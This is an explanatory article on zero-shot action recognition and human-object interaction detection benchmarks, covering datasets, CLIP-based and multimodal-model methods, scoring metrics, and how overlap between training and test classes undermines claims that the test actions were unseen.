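# Benchmarks for zero-shot action recognition and human-object interaction detection, and what they measure about machine social perception

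## What do these benchmarks ask a model to do?

Action recognition and human-object interaction detection are two tasks in computer vision, the field that builds programs to extract information from images and video. In action recognition, a model receives a short video clip and returns one label from a fixed list. Given ten seconds of someone at a bathroom mirror with a toothbrush, it should answer "brushing teeth". In human-object interaction detection, a model receives a still image and returns a box around each person, a box around the object the person is interacting with, and a verb that connects the two. For a street photograph, the answer might be boxes around a cyclist and a bicycle, with the verb "ride". The combination of person, ride and bicycle is called an interaction triplet.

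A benchmark for either task consists of clips or images that people have labelled and a rule for scoring a model's answers against those labels. Whether the scores measure how well machines perceive people depends on what the labels cover and how a model can arrive at them.

Both tasks have a zero-shot version, in which the model is tested on classes for which it had no labelled training examples. According to *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (Gowda, Sevilla-Lara and colleagues, 2021), the seen and unseen classes must not overlap, and the model must assign each test video a label from the unseen classes. In the "generalised" variant, it chooses from both sets, which is harder because models tend to favour the classes they were trained on. Gowda and colleagues also require that the unseen classes not overlap with those used in any earlier labelled training, a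 condition that much published work breaks.

For interaction detection, *Funnel-HOI* (Sarma, Talwarr and Sur, 2025) splits the classes in the same way and tests on images that contain both seen and unseen interactions. Each class is a verb-object pair, so an unseen class can combine a verb and an object that each appeared in training, but never together.

These benchmarks test zero-shot recognition because labelling is expensive. The standard interaction dataset has 117 verbs and 80 objects, which could form 9,360 pairs, too many to collect examples of each.

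### The datasets

Zero-shot action recognition still leans on two small and fairly old video collections. Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, gathered 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, about half of them sports. They cut those clips from only about 2,500 videos, so clips of one action come in groups that share a background or an actor. Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues (2011), in *HMDB*, took 6,766 clips of 51 actions from digitised films and the web. (The official download page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, now gives 6,849.)

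Kinetics is much larger, and researchers mostly use it for training. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected 306,245 clips of 400 actions, each about ten seconds long and from a different YouTube video. They searched for videos whose titles matched an action name, then ran still-image classifiers over the frames to find where the action seemed to occur, and cut ten seconds around that point. Paid workers watched each clip without sound and said whether they could see a human performing the action, and a clip needed three yes votes to be included. So a moment usually got into Kinetics because a single frame of it already looked like the action. Later editions grew to 600 and then 700 classes, and *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019) reports about 650,000 clips for the 700-class edition.

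The main image benchmark is HICO-DET, which Chao, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning to Detect Human-Object Interactions*. It addresses a weakness in earlier collections by including several interactions for each object. In Stanford 40 Actions, for example, "repairing a car" was the only class with a car in it, so a model could score well on "repairing" by recognising cars. For HICO-DET, annotators drew boxes around the people and objects involved, then linked each person to the right object, which produced 151,276 linked pairs. The classes are very uneven, with 138 of the 600 having fewer than ten training examples. "Repairing a mouse" had none until the team added an image.

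In *Visual Semantic Role Labeling*, Gupta and Malik (2015) built V-COCO by labelling 26 actions in photographs from COCO, a large object-detection dataset. Later papers, including *Interactiveness Field in Human-Object Interactions* (2022), count 29, apparently because "cut", "eat" and "hit" each have one slot for the tool and another for the thing acted on. SWiG-HOI has the widest vocabulary, with more than 5,500 distinct interactions according to *CrossHOI-Bench* (Lei, Wang and Tan, 2025). Wang, Yap and colleagues (2021) extracted it from an existing image collection in *Discovering Human Interactions with Large-Vocabulary Objects via Query and Multi-Scale Detection*.

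| Dataset | Where the material comes from | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | YouTube | 13,320 clips | 101 actions |
| HMDB51 | Films and web video | 6,766 clips | 51 actions |
| Kinetics-400 | YouTube | 306,245 clips | 400 actions |
| Kinetics-700 | YouTube | about 650,000 clips | 700 actions |
| HICO-DET | HICO, an earlier image collection | 47,776 images | 600 interactions (117 verbs, 80 objects) |
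| V-COCO | COCO photographs | 10,346 images, 16,199 people | 26 actions |
| SWiG-HOI | SWiG, an earlier image collection | about 59,000 images | 406 actions, 1,000 objects |

### Naming a class without examples

A model can only name an unseen class if it has some other way to connect pictures with words. The older of the two current methods is to match images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers (an embedding), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders until each image's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of its own text and away from those of other texts.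 Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, a user can embed a list of class names and pick the one whose embedding is closest to that of a new image. Models of this type are called contrastive vision-language models.

Suppose a clip shows a man brushing his teeth, and the three candidate labels are listed below. The similarities are invented. CLIP multiplies each similarity by a scale factor, then applies the softmax function. This function raises *e* to the power of each result and divides each of those values by their total, so that the shares add up to 100%.

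| Label | Cosine similarity | Share at scale 100 | Share at scale 14.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| brushing teeth | 0.28 | 95.0% | 48% |
| shaving beard | 0.25 | 4.7% | 31% |
| applying lipstick | 0.22 | 0.2% | 20% |

The model answers "brushing teeth" at either scale. In training, the scale started at about 14.3 and could not exceed 100. The 95% is a share among the three listed labels, not the probability that the man is brushing his teeth. If he were flossing, the model would still choose one of the three. Its answer also depends on what the other labels are. If they were "surfing" and "archery", the bathroom alone would probably be enough for the model to choose "brushing teeth".

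Wording also affects the result. Radford and colleagues note that a bare class name can be ambiguous, since "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete, and that captions are rarely single words. Replacing the bare name with "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, by 1.3 percentage points. Radford and colleagues also use "zero-shot" more loosely than Gowda and colleagues do, to mean generalising to a dataset the model was not trained on. The model may still have seen the tested actions, since CLIP's 400 million captioned training images very likely include some of people brushing their teeth.

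CLIP takes still images, so using it on video requires some way of combining frames. *Motion-Guided Semantic Alignment with Negative Prompts for Zero-Shot Video Action Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds small trainable modules, some of which separate fast-changing frames from steady ones. After training on Kinetics-400, the system reaches 55.2% accuracy on HMDB51, 82.2% on UCF101, and 72.4% on the classes that Kinetics-600 adds. CLIP without the additions gets 36.3% on HMDB51 and 58.3% on UCF101. A rival method in the same comparison, STDD, does slightly better on all three tests, at 55.9%, 85.2% and 75.1%. Systems like these are trained on labelled examples of 400 actions before they are tested on "unseen" ones.

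The second route is to ask a multimodal language model, which takes an image and text and replies in text, so the question can list the candidate interactions. In *Zero-shot HOI Detection with MLLM-based Detector-agnostic Interaction Recognition*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a separate program to find the people and objects. For each person-object pair, they then give the language model the image, the visual features of the boxes around the person and the object, and a list of interactions that suit the object. For a bird, the list might contain feeding, chasing and holding.

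The model did poorly when it answered freely. It tended to name one interaction when several applied, and it gave no usable confidence score, which the benchmark requires for scoring. Xuan and colleagues therefore compute how likely the model would be to write each candidate phrase as its answer, by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). If the tokens of "holding a bird" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the phrase would score 0.36. Phrases with more tokens tend to score lower, because each extra factor is at most 1. The method also requires running the model separately for each candidate, though a version trained further on the benchmark handles the whole list in one run.

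Cai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Multimodal Large Language Models for Training-Free Human-Object Interaction Detection*, use a pretrained model without further training. For each candidate action, they ask the model a question with three possible answers (true, false, unknown) and use the probability of "true" as the score. Since every action gets its own question, the system can detect that a person is both holding and riding the same bicycle. They also describe a risk in earlier systems of this kind, which they call "semantic circularity". A first guess about the interaction steers the search for the object, and whatever the search finds then seems to confirm the guess. To avoid this, they set the bounding boxes first, without reference to any particular interaction.

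In both of these systems, the object's category determines which verbs the model considers. Once the detector detects a bird, the model can't predict "ride", whatever the person's body is doing. This is sensible engineering, but it means that part of the answer comes from knowledge of what people usually do with birds.

### How the scoring works

Papers on action recognition mostly report accuracy, the share of test clips for which the model's first choice matches the dataset's label. Some report top-5 accuracy instead, which counts a clip as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses. Kay and colleagues recommended this for Kinetics because a clip may show two actions, such as texting while driving, but have only one label.

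Interaction detection needs a more elaborate scoring rule because the model has to find things as well as name them. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the true one. It is the area where the two boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 units on a side and the predicted box sits 2 units to the right of the true one, they share 80 square units and cover 120, for an IoU of 0.67. At 4 units to the right, they share 60 and cover 140, and the IoU drops to 0.43. In HICO-DET, a detection counts as correct only if the person's box and the object's box each have an IoU above 0.5 and the interaction label is right.

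Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the true instances that it found. The two pull against each other, because a model that reports more pairs will usually find more of the real ones and also make more mistakes. Average precision combines them for one class. The evaluator sorts the model's detections by confidence and recomputes both figures at each step down the list. Here is an invented case for "ride bicycle", with three true pairs in the test images and four detections:

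| Rank by confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall rises by a third at rank 1, where precision is 1.00, and by another third at rank 3, where it is 0.67. The model never finds the last pair, which contributes zero, so the average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0) / 3, or 0.56. (Evaluation scripts differ a little in how they smooth the curve.) If the model makes the same four detections but is most confident about one of the wrong ones, the correct pairs sit at ranks 2 and 3, and the score falls to 0.39. Because the score depends on the model's confidence as well as its answers, Xuan and colleagues could not rely on their model's text answers alone.

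Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these figures over all classes. Every class counts equally, however common it is, so the 138 rare interactions in HICO-DET make up 23% of the overall score. Chao and colleagues also report them separately. They define an easier "Known Object" setting, which tests each class only on images that contain its object, while the default setting tests each class on all test images. An mAP is not a percentage of correct answers. Specialised detectors (models built and trained for this task) were below 50% on HICO-DET when Lei and colleagues reviewed them, and some of the shortfall comes from valid interactions that the annotators never labelled.

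### Where social perception comes in

Psychologists use "social perception" to mean what people learn about others by watching them. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, describe it as working in layers. People see at a glance whether two others are interacting, apparently from the position, direction and movement of their bodies, and this helps them infer what those others believe and want. The ratings that Qin and Isik analyse illustrate the lower layer. Viewers watched silent three-second clips of two people and judged how far apart the two were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating, and whether they were physically acting together.

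None of the datasets in the table tests those judgements. Their labels describe who is doing what to which thing. Interaction between people accounts for only five of UCF101's 101 classes and seven of HMDB51's 51, and those seven include fencing and sword fighting. HICO-DET covers some of it by treating "person" as one of its 80 objects, so that hugging a person is an interaction in the same sense as holding a cup. SWiG-HOI goes further, with labels such as "encourage person". But the labels mostly leave out intention, emotion and relationship, so a hug at a funeral and a hug at an airport get the same label, although most viewers would say that different things are going on.

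Some of the omissions were deliberate. Gupta and Malik began with 30 verbs for V-COCO and dropped "pick", "place", "give" and "take" because a single image did not clearly show which was happening. That was reasonable for a dataset of photographs, but it removed giving and taking, which are among the most social physical acts. They also left small background figures unlabelled, reasoning that bystanders may not be doing anything interesting. But knowing who is standing by and watching can help a good deal in working out what is going on between people.

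A shortcut is a cue that predicts a dataset's labels but isn't part of what those labels mean. Kuehne and colleagues found an early example in UCF Sports, a small collection of nine sports actions. They trained one classifier on a coarse description of the scene layout, which carries no information about movement, and another on features that track local shape and motion over time. The scene classifier scored 60.0% and the motion-based one 58.6%. They attributed this to sports having typical settings, such as grass for ball games and water for swimming. Researchers use the term "static bias" for a model's reliance on background, objects or appearance instead of movement. Not every still cue is a shortcut, though. In the same paper, the positions of 14 body joints in a single frame were enough to classify the UCF Sports actions with over 98% accuracy, and a diver's posture is arguably part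 of what "diving" means.

Whether a shortcut matters depends on what the score is supposed to show. In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Radford and colleagues raise a version of this question about image datasets. They write that a dataset of house numbers from street photographs plainly measures the reading of street numbers, but that it is unclear what "real" task CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny object pictures, measures. UCF101 has decent validity as a test of sorting YouTube clips by topic, and a model that uses the water to recognise swimming is doing nothing wrong on that test. But an accuracy of 82% isn't enough to show that a model perceives what people do. That would take further evidence, such as results on clips that show water but nobody swimming.

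## Were the test actions really unseen?

A zero-shot score means little if the model had labelled examples of the test actions after all. Gowda and colleagues write their two rules against overlap as conditions on lists of classes. Let S be the seen classes, U the unseen ones, and P the classes in any labelled data used to train part of the model beforehand. Then:

S ∩ U = ∅

P ∩ U = ∅

The symbol ∩ means the items two lists share, and ∅ is the empty set. The second condition matters because most systems start with a pretrained network, one already trained on a larger dataset, and use it to turn each clip into a list of numbers called its visual features.

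The usual way of splitting the classes satisfies only the first condition. Researchers shuffle the 101 classes of UCF101, train on about half and test on the rest, then repeat this with new shuffles and average the results. *Elaborative Rehearsal for Zero-shot Action Recognition* (Chen and Huang, 2021) uses 50 splits. If archery falls in the test half, the model gets no archery clips from UCF101 in training. But its visual features usually come from a network trained on Kinetics-400, which also has an archery class and averages more than 700 clips per class. That network has already learned from labelled examples to group archery clips together and separate them from other sports, so the "zero-shot" step only has to attach the right name to the group.

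### The TruZe audit

To see how common this was, Gowda and colleagues compared Kinetics-400 with UCF101, HMDB51 and Olympics, a set of 783 sports videos in 16 classes. To match classes by appearance, they ran I3D, a video network trained on Kinetics-400, on every clip in the three datasets and recorded the Kinetics label it predicted. To match them by meaning, they used sen2vec, a program trained on Wikipedia that turns phrases into vectors, to find the Kinetics class name closest to each test class name. Matching by appearance found pairs that comparing names could miss. For example, I3D labelled UCF101's "typing" clips as "using computer".

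They then excluded a class from the unseen set if Kinetics had the same class, or a broader or narrower version of it. UCF101 has "cricket shot" and "cricket bowling", for example, and Kinetics has "playing cricket". They also excluded a class if both kinds of matching matched it to the same Kinetics class, such as "apply eye makeup" to "filling eyebrows". They checked these decisions by hand, except for the exact matches.

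| Dataset | Classes | Overlapping with Kinetics-400 | New split (seen/unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 101 | 70 | 70/31 |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 29 | 29/22 |
| Olympics | 16 | 13 | none, too few classes left |

Gowda and colleagues put the overlapping classes in the training set and the others in the test set. They called this the TruZe split, for "true zero-shot".

The exact counts depend on judgement. "Pizza tossing" stayed in the test although Kinetics has "making pizza", because nobody tosses the dough in the Kinetics clips. Ghosh, Saini and colleagues had removed more classes in *All About Knowledge Graphs for Actions* (2020), leaving only 23 for testing in UCF101 and 12 in HMDB51. *Tell me what you see* (Estevam, Laroca and colleagues, 2021) and *Telling Stories for Common Sense Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (Gowda and Sevilla-Lara, 2023) both give slightly different numbers for TruZe's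 UCF101 split, with 67 seen classes and 34 unseen. On any of these counts, roughly two-thirds or more of UCF101's actions have a counterpart in Kinetics-400.

Gowda and colleagues then tested six methods on TruZe and on ten random splits of the same size, so that random guessing would be equally accurate on both. The figures are percentages of clips classified correctly.

| Method | UCF101, random | UCF101, TruZe | HMDB51, random | HMDB51, TruZe |
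|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latem | 21.4 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 9.4 |
| SYNC | 22.1 | 15.3 | 18.1 | 11.6 |
| BiDiLEL | 21.3 | 15.7 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| OD | 28.4 | 22.9 | 30.6 | 21.7 |
| E2E | 46.6 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 31.5 |
| CLASTER | 47.1 | 45.2 | 36.6 | 33.2 |

Every method did worse on TruZe, and the largest fall was 8.9 points, for OD on HMDB51. In few-shot tests, which give the model one to five examples of each class, the largest fall was 17.1 points.

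### Leakage or a harder test?

Gowda and colleagues attribute the drops to leakage, meaning that the random splits tested models on classes their networks had already been trained on. But a new set of test classes can also be harder. Actions with no counterpart in Kinetics may be unusual and unlike anything in the training set, so a model could do badly on them whatever its pretraining.

The table alone can't show whether leakage caused the falls in score. Gowda and colleagues introduce Latem, SYNC and BiDiLEL as methods that use improved dense trajectories, which are hand-designed descriptions of how points in the picture move from frame to frame. These features aren't trained on Kinetics, so they can't leak information from it. Yet the three methods lost between 5.6 and 8.4 points, more than CLASTER, which did use Kinetics features. If their scores in the table come from trajectories, leakage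 can't explain their losses, and TruZe must be harder for some other reason.

Gowda and colleagues don't state which features produced those rows. In a separate comparison, they ran methods once with trajectories and once with I3D features, and the choice of split made a large difference only with I3D. This is the right control, and it suggests that the rows in the table used I3D after all. However, the comparison relied on hand-annotated attributes of each action, such as whether it involves moving a leg, and these exist for UCF101 but not for HMDB51. The HMDB51 results, where most of the falls were larger, therefore have no such check.

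E2E's developers trained it on Kinetics after removing classes whose names closely matched the test classes. It scored only 1.1 points lower on UCF101 and 1.7 points lower on HMDB51 with the TruZe classes than with a random selection. Chen and Huang consider that removal too lenient, so leakage may explain part of even this small drop.

Some of the smaller falls could also be chance, since TruZe is a single split and scores vary a good deal between splits. According to Gowda and Sevilla-Lara, CLASTER's accuracy on ordinary half-and-half splits has a standard deviation of 5.4 points on UCF101 and 4.6 on HMDB51. Its falls of 1.9 and 3.4 points are smaller than those deviations. OD's standard deviation is just under three points on each dataset, so its falls of 5.5 and 8.9 points are harder to attribute to chance.

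Comparing models trained on different data but given the same test avoids the question of whether one set of test classes is harder than another. *Cross-modal Representation Learning for Zero-shot Action Recognition* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2022) allows a limited comparison of this kind. A model trained from scratch on Kinetics-700, without the classes whose names closely matched ones in UCF101 or HMDB51, scored 58.7% on random halves of UCF101. That training set had 664 classes. Leaving out matches with a third dataset, ActivityNet, reduced it to 605 classes and the score to 55.9%. Some of the 59 extra classes may have resembled UCF101 actions closely enough to help, but removing them also left the model with less training data, so leakage may not explain all of the 2.8-point difference.

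The gap between the two kinds of split can be much wider for newer methods. Gowda and Sevilla-Lara's SDR system uses step-by-step descriptions of each action, mostly from WikiHow, to generate artificial visual features for classes it has no clips of. With features from a CLIP-based model, SDR scored 73.4% on half-and-half splits of UCF101 and 53.9% on TruZe, even though TruZe gave it fewer labels to choose from (34 instead of about 50). With I3D features, it scored 62.9% and 49.7%. These figures don't separate leakage from difficulty either, but they show how much a score can depend on which classes are tested.

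### Scoring seen and unseen classes together

In generalised zero-shot testing, where the labels on offer include the seen classes, a model can do well on those by hardly ever predicting an unseen one. Researchers therefore combine the two accuracies with a harmonic mean:

H = 2 × seen × unseen / (seen + unseen)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. A model that scores 90% on seen classes and 10% on unseen ones has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. If it never gets an unseen class right, its harmonic mean is zero.

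OD's results on HMDB51 show what this does in practice. On random splits, it got 58.5% on seen classes and 34.1% on unseen ones, for a harmonic mean of 43.1%. On TruZe, seen accuracy rose to 62.8% and unseen accuracy fell to 24.7%:

2 × 62.8 × 24.7 / (62.8 + 24.7) = 35.5%

The ordinary average would have fallen by only 2.6 points, from 46.3% to 43.8%, while the harmonic mean fell by 7.6 points. Seen accuracy probably rose because TruZe moves the classes that overlap with Kinetics into the seen set, where the pretrained network has an advantage.

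### The new classes in Kinetics-600

Chen and Huang built a new test from classes added to Kinetics, rather than cleaning up the old datasets. After accounting for classes that had only been renamed, removed or split, they had 220 in Kinetics-600 that were not in Kinetics-400. Researchers train a model on Kinetics-400, choose its settings using 60 of the new classes, and test it on the other 160. Chen and Huang divided the new classes at random three times, and each test has about 14,000 clips. Later papers often call the benchmark Kinetics-220.

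Its size makes the scores steadier. Chen and Huang's model got 42.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the three divisions, compared with 4.6 points for their HMDB51 result. Older methods that they reran got between 22% and 24%. They also compared their model with a simple classifier trained on labelled videos, which scored 31.8% with one video per class, 45.0% with two and 72.7% with 100. Their zero-shot model therefore did almost as well as the classifier trained on two examples of every action.

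Even here, "no examples" is true only of the model's training. Chen and Huang represented each action by a short definition, because class names can mislead. "Fidgeting" in Kinetics, for instance, means playing with a fidget spinner. Annotators wrote these definitions by editing sentences from Wikipedia and dictionaries, and they watched a few example videos of each action to help them.

### Scores in 2026

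Recent systems mostly adapt CLIP by training it further on Kinetics-400. P2CLIP is one such system, introduced in *Revisiting Natural Language Prompts from Large Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Video Recognition* (He, Liu and Xing, 2026). *TACO* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) penalises changes during training that would distort the relations CLIP had already learned between images and text. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are a smaller and a larger version of CLIP's image encoder.

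| System | Labelled Kinetics-400 training | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics-600, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | no | 74.9% | 46.7% | 59.8% |
| P2CLIP, ViT-B/16 | yes | 85.1% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| TACO, ViT-B/16 | yes | 85.6% | 60.0% | 77.0% |
| TACO, ViT-L/14 | yes | 91.4% | 64.2% | 83.9% |

The UCF101 and HMDB51 columns include the classes that overlap with Kinetics-400. TruZe has been available since 2021, but many papers still don't use it. Wang and colleagues mention excluding overlapping classes when they test on Kinetics-600, but don't mention doing so for UCF101 or HMDB51. Zhu and colleagues define the task in a way that allows overlap. They require only that the training and test lists share fewer classes than the two lists contain combined, which is true of any two lists that differ by even one class.

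A worst-case calculation shows the most that the overlap could be inflating these results. Suppose the larger TACO model classifies every clip from the 70 overlapping UCF101 classes correctly, and every class has the same number of clips. Those clips would account for 69.3 of its 91.4 points. The remaining 31 classes, which make up 30.7% of the test, would have to supply the other 22.1 points, so the model would be classifying 72% of their clips correctly. That is a respectable minimum for classes with no counterpart in Kinetics-400. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 17% for HMDB51, so the 64.2% score there is much more open to doubt. Reporting accuracy separately on the TruZe classes would measure what these minimums only estimate.

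Testing conditions also change the scores by more than most new methods do. P2CLIP scores 91.1% on UCF101 when it chooses among half of the classes and 85.1% when it chooses among all of them. On HMDB51 the score drops further, from 66.6% to 55.2%. Baseline figures vary too. The table's 74.9% on UCF101 for CLIP without video training comes from Zhu and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues report 58.3% for a CLIP-only baseline with the same encoder. The wording of the labels or the sampling of frames might explain the difference, but an improvement over "plain CLIP" can look much larger or smaller depending on which figure a paper uses.

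Some of the progress comes from better text descriptions of the actions. He and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each action so as to distinguish it from the five with the most similar class names. The description of "ice climbing" included ice axes and crampons, which rock climbers and abseilers wouldn't have. Together with more general descriptions, these raised accuracy from 81.2% to 84.5% on UCF101 and from 48.8% to 53.9% on HMDB51. So the score partly measures how well a language model can describe the test actions.

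The Kinetics-600 column is the most informative because the test excludes classes that were already in Kinetics-400. CLIP scores 59.8% there without training on any labelled action clips, well above the 42.1% that Chen and Huang's model achieved in 2021 after training on 400 actions. Zhu and colleagues also found that adapted models still depend heavily on CLIP's original training. When they restored CLIP's original text encoder in a conventionally adapted model, its average score across the three benchmarks barely changed, from 66.3% to 66.2%. Restoring the original image encoder lowered the score by about five points. Training on Kinetics therefore improves how the model processes video, but its ability to interpret new class names seems to come mostly from CLIP's original training data.

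### What "unseen" means after training on the web

Checking that P ∩ U = ∅ requires a list of P. CLIP's captioned training images come with no list of classes, and OpenAI hasn't released the images. Radford and colleagues did search them for copies of test images. Across their test datasets, the median share of duplicates was 2.2%, and the highest was 21.5%. Memorising duplicates would raise accuracy on them, but on Kinetics-700 it was 20% lower, because many of the "duplicates" were black frames between shots. Duplicated test images therefore explain little of CLIP's performance. But this doesn't show that the actions were unseen, since a model can train on thousands of photographs of archery without seeing any of the test clips.

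In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues tried to count such photographs. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including UCF101's action names, and searched for them in public image collections used to train CLIP-type models. For each concept, they counted the images whose captions contained every word of its name and which a separate program had also tagged as showing it.

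Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 images of an action added eight points (an invented figure), gaining another eight would require increasing the total to 10,000. Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained entirely on synthetic images, and after removing the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, although that removal lowered accuracy. They concluded that results like CLIP's don't count as zero-shot generalisation, because the training data already contained the test concepts.

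Their second test used 290 of the rarest concepts, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird". Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for larger models. Rarity may not fully explain the gap, since a wormsnake is also hard to tell from other small brown snakes.

The evidence for actions is weaker than the headline result suggests. UCF101 is only one of the 17 classification datasets averaged in the main curves. The caption search also splits names into separate words, so a caption about a woman "brushing her hair and showing her white teeth" would match "brushing teeth". The image tagger might catch that mistake, but it has to recognise the action from a still picture. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on the original study, reuse its counting method in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization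 of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They limit their analysis to physical objects because they think the method can't reliably count actions.

Their results on objects are more favourable to CLIP. They selected photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in the training data, although each object did, and tested whether models could match the photographs with their captions. When given a caption and asked to find its photograph, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict success from the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. For a pair of objects with 10,000 and 100 training images, that mean is √(10,000 × 100), or 1,000, so a rare object lowers the predicted success for the whole combination.

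*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiments, CLIP and multimodal language models built on it were much more accurate on pairs of concepts that appear together more often than chance would predict. The tests may partly explain the difference. Wiedemer and colleagues' main results count an answer as correct if it is among the model's top ten, and a model can often find the right photograph by recognising just one of its objects. Recognising an action is a different problem, because a toothbrush and a mouth can appear in the same picture without anyone brushing their teeth.

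Newer video models also make it harder to separate labelled from unlabelled data. *Action100M* (2026) describes a collection of 147 million video segments, cut from 1.2 million instructional videos. AI models, rather than people, wrote several descriptions of each segment, including a "brief action" averaging 3.2 words, about the length of a class name. Training on this data raised one model's score from 39.5% to 64.8% on Kinetics-400, and from 3.9% to 19.3% on Something-Something V2, a dataset of people doing simple things with objects. The paper calls these results zero-shot, and the model did not train on either benchmark's labels. But it did train on millions of clips with short action names attached, and a model can learn much the same from those names whether a person or a program wrote them.

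For multimodal language models, "zero-shot" often means only that the prompt contains no worked examples. *VideoNet* (2026), a benchmark of actions from specialised fields, uses the term this way. The model receives a video, the name of an action and its field, and has to say whether the video shows that action, so guessing gets 50%. Its developers think such models already know roughly as much about these actions as expert communities publish online, and mainly struggle to connect this knowledge to small details of movement. If they are right, the model may already know about even a specialised action, and only recognising it on video may be new.

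## What is held out in zero-shot interaction detection?

An action class such as archery is a single label, so a model either had labelled examples of it or didn't. An interaction class combines a verb and an object, so researchers can hold out the verb, the object or only the combination. HICO-DET has standard tests for all three. In each, the model still gets a lot of information about the "unseen" classes, and those classes aren't always harder than the ones it trained on.

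### The standard settings

Bansal, Rambhatla and colleagues (2020) ran two of the early tests in *Detecting Human-Object Interactions via Functional Generalization*. In the first, they held out 120 of HICO-DET's 600 interactions but kept every object in at least one of the other 480. Shen and colleagues had run a similar test in 2018 without publishing their list of classes, so Bansal and colleagues averaged results over five random lists. In the second test, they picked 12 of the 80 objects at random and held out all 100 interactions with them.

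Later researchers mostly replaced the random combinations with two lists based on how common each interaction is. Sarma and colleagues trace these lists to a 2020 paper by Hou and colleagues. *Locality-Aware Zero-Shot Human-Object Interaction Detection* (Kim, Jung and Cho, 2025) describes the "rare-first" list as the 120 least frequent interactions and the "non-rare-first" list as the 120 most frequent. In 2022, Liao and colleagues introduced GEN-VLKT, a detector that uses CLIP's text embeddings to recognise interactions, and added a test with unseen verbs. They held out 20 of the 117 verbs, which removes 84 interactions.

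| Setting | Held out | Unseen/seen interactions | Example of an unseen class | Related classes still in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-first combinations | 120 rarest pairs | 120/480 | washing a bicycle | riding a bicycle, washing an airplane |
| Non-rare-first combinations | 120 most common pairs | 120/480 | riding a bicycle | washing a bicycle, riding an elephant |
| Unseen objects | 12 of 80 objects | 100/500 | feeding a zebra | feeding a bird |
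| Unseen verbs | 20 of 117 verbs | 84/516 | inspecting an airplane | boarding an airplane |

The examples illustrate each rule and may not be on the actual lists.

The rare-first setting barely reduces the training data, because the 120 rarest classes have fewer than ten training examples each, or at most 1,080 of roughly 120,000 in total. The non-rare-first setting removes the largest classes instead. Sarma and colleagues used it to test the parts of their system because it leaves the fewest examples to learn from.

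Scores also depend on which classes are held out. Across five random lists, Sarma and colleagues' detector averaged 24.5% on unseen combinations, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. (All scores in this section are mAP.) The four settings in the table each use one fixed list, so published results don't show this variation. A half-point lead in one of these settings might not hold up with a different list.

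### What the model still gets

In the unseen-object setting, part of the system has usually been trained on the "unseen" objects. Most systems find people and objects with a separately trained detector, and Bansal and colleagues point out that COCO, the usual training set for such detectors, has the same 80 object categories as HICO-DET. A detector trained on COCO has therefore learned from labelled boxes around objects in every "unseen" category.

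Bansal and colleagues avoided COCO in their own zero-shot tests by using a detector trained on Open Images. It could find 545 kinds of object, but these left out a few of HICO-DET's 80, and the researchers accepted the lower score. The detector had still trained on labelled boxes for most of the 80, while the part of the system that recognises interactions had not trained on the 12 held-out objects.

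Later work is less strict. In *Visual Diversity and Region-aware Prompt Learning for Zero-shot HOI Detection*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure for systems with a separate detector. Researchers first train DETR, a widely used object detector, on the boxes in HICO-DET's training images, then train the interaction part. The paper mentions no exception for held-out objects when it describes the detector's training. Xuan and colleagues also use DETR in one version of their system and don't say whether its training included the 12 objects. Their other versions use Grounding-DINO and YOLO-World, which can search for any object by name.

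The detector seems to matter a great deal for unseen objects. GEN-VLKT and HOICLIP, which learn to detect objects and recognise interactions together from the same images, score only 10.5% and 16.2%. CLIP4HOI, which has a separate detector, scores 31.8%. On rare-first combinations, where every object appears in training, CLIP4HOI leads HOICLIP by only three points, so most of its 15.6-point lead on unseen objects probably comes from its ability to detect them.

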